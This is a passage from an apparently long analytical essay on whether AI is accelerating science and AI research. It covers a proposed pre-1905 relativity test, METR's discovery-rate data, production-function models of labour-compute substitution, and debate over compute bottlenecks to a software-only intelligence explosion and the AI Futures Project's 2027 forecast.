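Newton's second law illustrates the last of these. People already talked about force and mass, but writing *F* = *ma* changed what both words meant. The strongest theories also predict things that nobody can yet measure. Einstein's theory of general relativity implied gravitational waves about a century before anyone detected them.

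The proofs of 2026 clearly meet the first condition, and they meet part of the second, since they combine concepts from distant fields. They provide little evidence about the third, because studying primes doesn't yield unexpected measurements that force mathematicians to redefine what a number is. Even a machine that could prove every open conjecture in mathematics might be unable to establish a new physical law, so Anderson and Abrahams could accept all the proofs without changing their minds.

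Kaiser and colleagues also want machine-made theories to be intelligible, and they suggest a score for this:

I = 1 − N_E / N_O

A theory's score is 1 − N_E/N_O, where N_O is the number of quantities the theory relates and N_E is the number of constants that must be measured. Newton's second law relates three quantities and has no such constants, so it scores 1. His law of gravitation relates four quantities and has one constant, so it scores 3/4. AlphaFold relates only two quantities, an amino acid sequence and a protein shape, but its fitted tables of weights count as constants, so it scores about −2,000.

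The score distinguishes a compact law from a huge fitted model but does not measure depth. Einstein's *E* = *mc*² scores 1/2, and so does the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. A machine could easily produce a short formula that has an excellent score but contains no new concept.

### The pre-1905 test

A more direct test would be whether a machine can repeat a past scientific revolution. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) suggests giving an AI system all the scientific data available up to 1905 and asking whether it can discover special relativity. He doubts that current systems could. He argues that language models recombine what they have learned, while relativity required physicists to abandon their framework. He also worries that if AI systems mainly speed up normal science, a flood of small results could make paradigm shifts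 rarer.

Relativity may owe more to recombination than this suggests. By 1905 Lorentz had published most of the equations, and Poincaré had applied his view of simultaneity to them. A model could get very close to relativity by combining these. The revolutionary part would be Einstein's denial that there is a single true answer about which distant events happen at the same time. A model that derived the right equations but kept the ether would have matched Lorentz, and the test should not count that as a success.

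The test is hard to run fairly. Current models were trained on thousands of explanations of relativity, so someone would have to train a new one entirely on texts that predate the theory. A modern footnote in a scanned book could reveal the answer. The question could also reveal it, because asking whether the speed of light might be the same for everyone supplies the missing step.

The small amount of historical text is another problem. In December 2025 a team based largely at the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of language models trained from scratch on about 80 billion tokens of historical writing. Meta's Llama-3 was trained on nearly 200 times as much text. The Zurich models are meant to help scholars study the views of a period, not to make discoveries. Even the earliest version includes text up to 1913, by which time physicists had been discussing relativity for eight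 years. The models show that training only on historical text is possible, but the test would need an earlier cut-off and probably a much more capable model.

A single failure would also prove very little. Thousands of physicists had the same books and journals in 1905, and almost none found the theory. It would be better to run many copies of the model and count how many give up absolute simultaneity without a hint. A success would be much more informative if nobody could find a leak, because it would show the kind of mechanism that Anderson and Abrahams could not see.

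### Have discoveries accelerated?

Individual successes do not show whether science as a whole is moving faster. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected every public series of discoveries they could find and looked for a change in pace around January 2026. They counted any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including faster versions of existing programs.

| Series | Earlier pace | 2026 |
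|---|---|---|
| Security flaws reported in OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws reported in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New papers in combinatorics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | No faster |

The discovery of security flaws accelerated most. Of the 39 flaws found in OpenSSL, METR could confirm that AI had found 18. Discoveries of serious flaws increased less than those of minor ones. In half a year, reports of flaws grew by 45%, but the number of flaws that attackers exploited grew by only 10%. People searching with a better tool seem to be finding many flaws that matter less.

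METR thought progress in mathematics had probably accelerated slightly, based partly on three problems from well-known lists that AI had helped to solve in 2026. Counting papers would exaggerate the change. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined papers posted online up to June and found that researchers were producing more papers, but each one did not seem to contain more theorems, figures or tables than before.

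METR found no clear acceleration in the seven optimisation series, which included data compression, the matrix-multiplication exponent and both training contests. METR called this a puzzle, because optimisation has the kind of automatic score that AlphaEvolve needs. People may have spent more on finding security flaws, or AI may be better suited to some kinds of problem. Stockfish and the others are also mature programs that experts have been tuning for years, so they probably have fewer easy gains left than a browser has undiscovered bugs.

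The note's mathematics section was out of date within months. In August METR listed six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as open. By the end of November OpenAI had released a proof for one of the six, on fluid flow, and Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The matrix-multiplication exponent also fell suddenly. All human improvements since 2010 had lowered it by 0.0024, and OpenAI's method lowered it by about 0.12, roughly fifty times as much.

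METR's other suggested explanation for the flat series is secrecy. Companies have good reason to publish a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but keep a better training method to themselves. Public records may therefore show AI's contribution to mathematics far better than its contribution to AI research. A flat line in a public contest is weak evidence about what happens inside the companies.

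## Economic models of automated research

The companies that keep their training methods secret also hold most of the data on what limits their research. Economists have studied these limits by asking what inputs research needs. Machine learning research needs labour, to think of ideas and write code, and compute, to run experiments. AI systems could make the labour extremely abundant while chips remain expensive. Progress might then speed up enormously, or it might stop at the limit of the compute available for experiments.

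### Labour, compute and substitution

Economists describe this with a *production function*, a formula for how much output a combination of inputs yields:

F = (a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r)^(1/r)

F is the amount of effective research, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The exponent *r* sets how easily one input can replace the other. Doubling both inputs doubles F.

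Economists usually convert *r* into the *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1 − r). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use about 0.5% more compute per researcher when the elasticity is 0.5, and about 2% more when it is 2. The inputs are *complements* if the elasticity is below 1 and *substitutes* if it is above 1. With complements, such as lorries and drivers, a shortage of one makes extra units of the other nearly useless.

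Suppose that AI multiplies research labour by 1,000 while compute stays the same, and that *a* is 0.5. K, L and F all start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1, so

F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 2

The labour term is almost zero, but the compute term is still 0.5, so even infinite labour could not raise F above 2. With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes √(K·L), which gives 32. With an elasticity of 2, *r* is 0.5 and F is (0.5 + 0.5·√1,000)², or 266.

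| Elasticity | Twice the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 266 | No ceiling |

A low elasticity corresponds to the tool-driven picture in the sense that tools are the scarce input. Once thinking is abundant, a shortage of chips limits progress. A high elasticity corresponds to the idea-driven picture, because enough thinking can make up for missing chips. The match is loose, since researchers also spend much of their labour building tools. AI labour also requires chips, and a chip that runs an AI researcher cannot run an experiment at the same time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

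The question is hard to settle with today's data because doubling a company's research labour would raise its output by a similar factor, between 1.33 and 1.46, whichever elasticity is correct (see the column for doubled labour). The differences become enormous only after labour has grown far beyond anything in the historical record.

### Estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of AI companies. They wanted to know whether AI could set off a *software-only intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without any new chips. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

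dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ

Here θ is a constant, φ describes whether new improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows with A, which creates the feedback loop.

If the elasticity is below 1, F has a ceiling. An explosion then requires φ to be above 1, but in that case a fixed number of human researchers could have caused one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires only that φ + λ exceed 1. With invented values of 0.5 for φ and 0.6 for λ, growth explodes if labour and compute are substitutes and slows toward zero if they are complements.

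To estimate the elasticity, they looked at how companies responded as compute got cheaper. If a company minimises its costs, then

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where σ is the elasticity, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and give 27 observations, each for one company in one year. On this specification, σ is 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes.

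The other specification replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. This makes sense if researchers have to test ideas at nearly full scale, because each experiment then needs more compute as the models grow. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

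The two results conflict because the price of the input fell by one measure and rose by the other. A unit of calculation became much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-full-size experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. That looks like substitution for labor if the input was getting cheaper, but if it was getting more expensive, it suggests that companies could not do without it.

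Neither estimate is strong enough to rely on. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, the first estimate fell from 2.58, which indicates substitutes, to 0.89, which is slightly within the range for complements. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption weakens the second estimate most, because the number of full-size experiments is research compute divided by training compute. The assumption therefore keeps that number the same every year, even though they wanted to measure its effect.

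### Estimates from 2026

Both economists also worked on a broader study in September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In it, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the earlier findings on substitution inconclusive and do not offer a new elasticity. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. That would make research compute nine times training compute, rather than a third of it. A constant error in this ratio would not change the estimated elasticity, but a ratio that changed over the years could.

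Instead of the elasticity, Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the whole feedback loop would have to be. Progress keeps accelerating on fixed inputs if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

(algorithmic gain from research effort) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

They put the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, because multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research at least about 15% more productive.

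The actual figure seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. Anthropic engineers surveyed in 2026 said that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or a gain of about 9%, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. But 9% is an average, and they think the gain per point has been rising. If compute and labour are complements, it should eventually fall as researchers run short of compute for experiments.

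*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models another possible limit. It treats research as a set of tasks that all have to get done, so the tasks that only people can do may hold back the rest. More capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The model deliberately leaves out compute for experiments, so it addresses whether AI can replace human labour but not whether labour can replace chips.

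### The case for a limit

With so little data, much of the debate consists of argument. The case that chips will limit automated research has four steps:

1. The most important improvements show their full benefit only in large training runs.
2. Small experiments therefore miss these improvements or rank them too low.
3. A fixed stock of chips allows only so many large experiments, however many researchers there are.
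4. Additional AI researchers would soon have far more promising ideas than they could properly test.

Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. The mixture-of-experts design might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵, while another method reduces it by a factor of 1.3 at both sizes. A laboratory with enough computing power for 10²⁷ operations could make ten million of the small runs, but the results would lead it to choose the second method, which saves less in large runs. It could make only 100 of the large runs. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises the same problem for automated researchers with small experiment budgets.

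Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version with a formula in which A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 increases capability from 10 to 100. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the computer is too small to use the better algorithms. Progress would stop there until somebody built more chips, however clever the AI researchers were.

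The claim about important improvements has good historical support. In the re-runs of old language-model designs, scale-dependent improvements accounted for most of the estimated gain. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies were increasing compute very quickly in those years, which gave them a reason to look for methods that suit large runs. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do.

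Scale-dependent benefits also don't necessarily make small experiments misleading. Gundlach's team detected the transformer's growing advantage with a series of small experiments, although a single one would have missed it. But they knew which design to test, and a new method might show no benefit below a certain size. Davidson accepts that scale-dependent methods count against a software-only explosion, but he guesses that the effect is small.

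### Ways around the limit

The opposing case is that abundant labour would get more out of the same chips. AI systems could choose experiments better, make the code faster, and build new software tools.

The gain from choosing experiments better depends on how much compute researchers now waste. Perfect judgement would only double useful output if half of experiments teach them nothing, but it could raise output a hundredfold if 99 in 100 teach them nothing. There is some evidence that AI judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of human and AI decisions about what to do next in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 beat the human researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. This shows that the models are choosing better between available options, but it doesn't measure how much compute those choices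 save.

Faster code increases the amount of useful calculation that each chip does. The gain is limited, because a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Faster code also may not allow more experiments if they have to be close to the size of the leading models. A company that makes its code twice as fast can run twice as many experiments of the old size. But if it also uses the faster code to train a leading model twice as large, each full-size experiment needs twice as much calculation, so the company can run no more of them than before.

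New software tools are more promising, because they could remove the need for large experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second specification, the number of useful experiments is

E = x · (research compute / training compute)

where x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed. An AI system that found a way to extrapolate reliably from runs a ten-thousandth of full size would multiply the number of experiments by ten without a single new chip. People have done this before, when they used scaling laws to predict the loss of a large model from small ones. So chips could be scarce, and the remedy could be an idea that researchers then use as a tool.

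Even if none of this worked, progress would stop only if the supply of chips did. With an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited labour, F equals 2K, so research grows as fast as compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total computing capacity for AI grows 3.3-fold a year. Companies can also spend the money they earn from better AI on more chips. Progress can therefore get only so far ahead of the chip supply. Time may be another limit. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider whether the time needed to train each new system could slow the loop. A three-month training run delays a thousand AI researchers as much as it delays ten people.

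### Cheap experiments and new methods

A shortage of compute could also change which research gets done. AI agents can make the most progress on problems where experiments need little compute and a program can score the results, such as speeding up the code that runs a trained model. New network designs are harder to judge because testing them may require a large training run and several measures of success. If agents choose work that they can easily test, they may keep refining existing methods.

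Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a burst of progress that then fades. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and that their costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If A₁ and A₂ are both 2, overall efficiency A is 1. If AI agents then make the easily scored process a thousand times as efficient, A₂ rises to 2,000, but A rises only to about 2, because the other process now accounts for nearly all of the cost. This is the same formula as for complements, with kinds of improvement in place of labour and compute.

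The language-model speedrun provides some evidence of fading. METR researchers interviewed contributors and estimated that each 1% of extra speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. An AI agent found its first improvements much more cheaply, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Cunningham compares the agent to an apple picker who quickly takes the low apples and cannot reach the rest. The agent's results come from a single run, published in July, and newer models have done better on related tasks.

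In 2026, AI systems solved famous mathematical problems with little more than known methods and a proof checker, which is a reason to doubt that scoring results with little compute leads only to small refinements. However, a proof checker is reliable for problems of any size, while the result of a small training run may not hold for a large one. These proofs therefore show what agents can do when they have a reliable test that takes little compute, and much of machine learning has no such test.

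A search of this kind would also be subject to the hardware lottery. Agents that score ideas by their speed on today's chips would reject any idea that needs a different chip, much faster and more thoroughly than people did. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an agent pursuing a narrow score might discover something general by accident, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. Whether agents find new methods may depend as much on what companies ask them to optimise as on how many chips they have.

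### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is much more confident. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

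This reversed an earlier change of mind. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) had moved the group's date for fully automated coding three to five years later, in large part because the group had come to expect less speed-up before that point. What changed its view most was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent doubling in the company's pace. From this, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.)

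The forecast combines several methods, which treat limited compute differently. The simplest extend recent trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do, and give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Extending a trend assumes that a shortage of chips will not slow research much more than it does now. One of these methods extrapolates *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments, so it relies on the best-known way to make progress with limited compute. A toy model borrowed from Davidson gives a date in 2027, but it assumes that a software-only explosion happens.

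The group's full model simulates many possible futures under different assumptions. For the new forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Three months before the new forecast, even their most aggressive forecaster had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Selecting such unusual simulations probably favours those in which extra AI labour achieves a lot despite limited compute. If so, the forecast is optimistic about compute largely because of one number about one company.

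That number is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of an acceleration of 1.4, AI alone contributed a factor of only about 1.3. That factor could be smaller still if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic mostly adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

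METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but Davidson notes that METR was not confident about this and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. He thinks the assessment shows that AI is adding much more research labour than he had expected, but he has changed his mind only slightly about how much that labour can achieve without more compute. He considers an explosion more likely than it seemed before, but still uncertain.

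Under the production function, a speed-up of 1.7 is consistent with very different outcomes. The table below again assumes that *a* is 0.5 and that the pace of progress is proportional to F. Each row starts with the increase in labour that would explain Anthropic's speed-up, then multiplies labour by a further ten while compute grows at its usual rate.

| Elasticity | Increase in labour that gives a speed-up of 1.7 | Speed-up after ten times more labour |
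|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 times | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.9 times | 5.4 |
| 2 | 2.6 times | 9.3 |

The fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported lies between the first two rows, but it is too unreliable for us to choose between them. The company has already had most of the acceleration that AI labour can give it if the elasticity is 0.5, but most of it is still to come if the elasticity is 2. If AI labour keeps growing as fast as it did in 2026, the difference should be obvious within a year or two.
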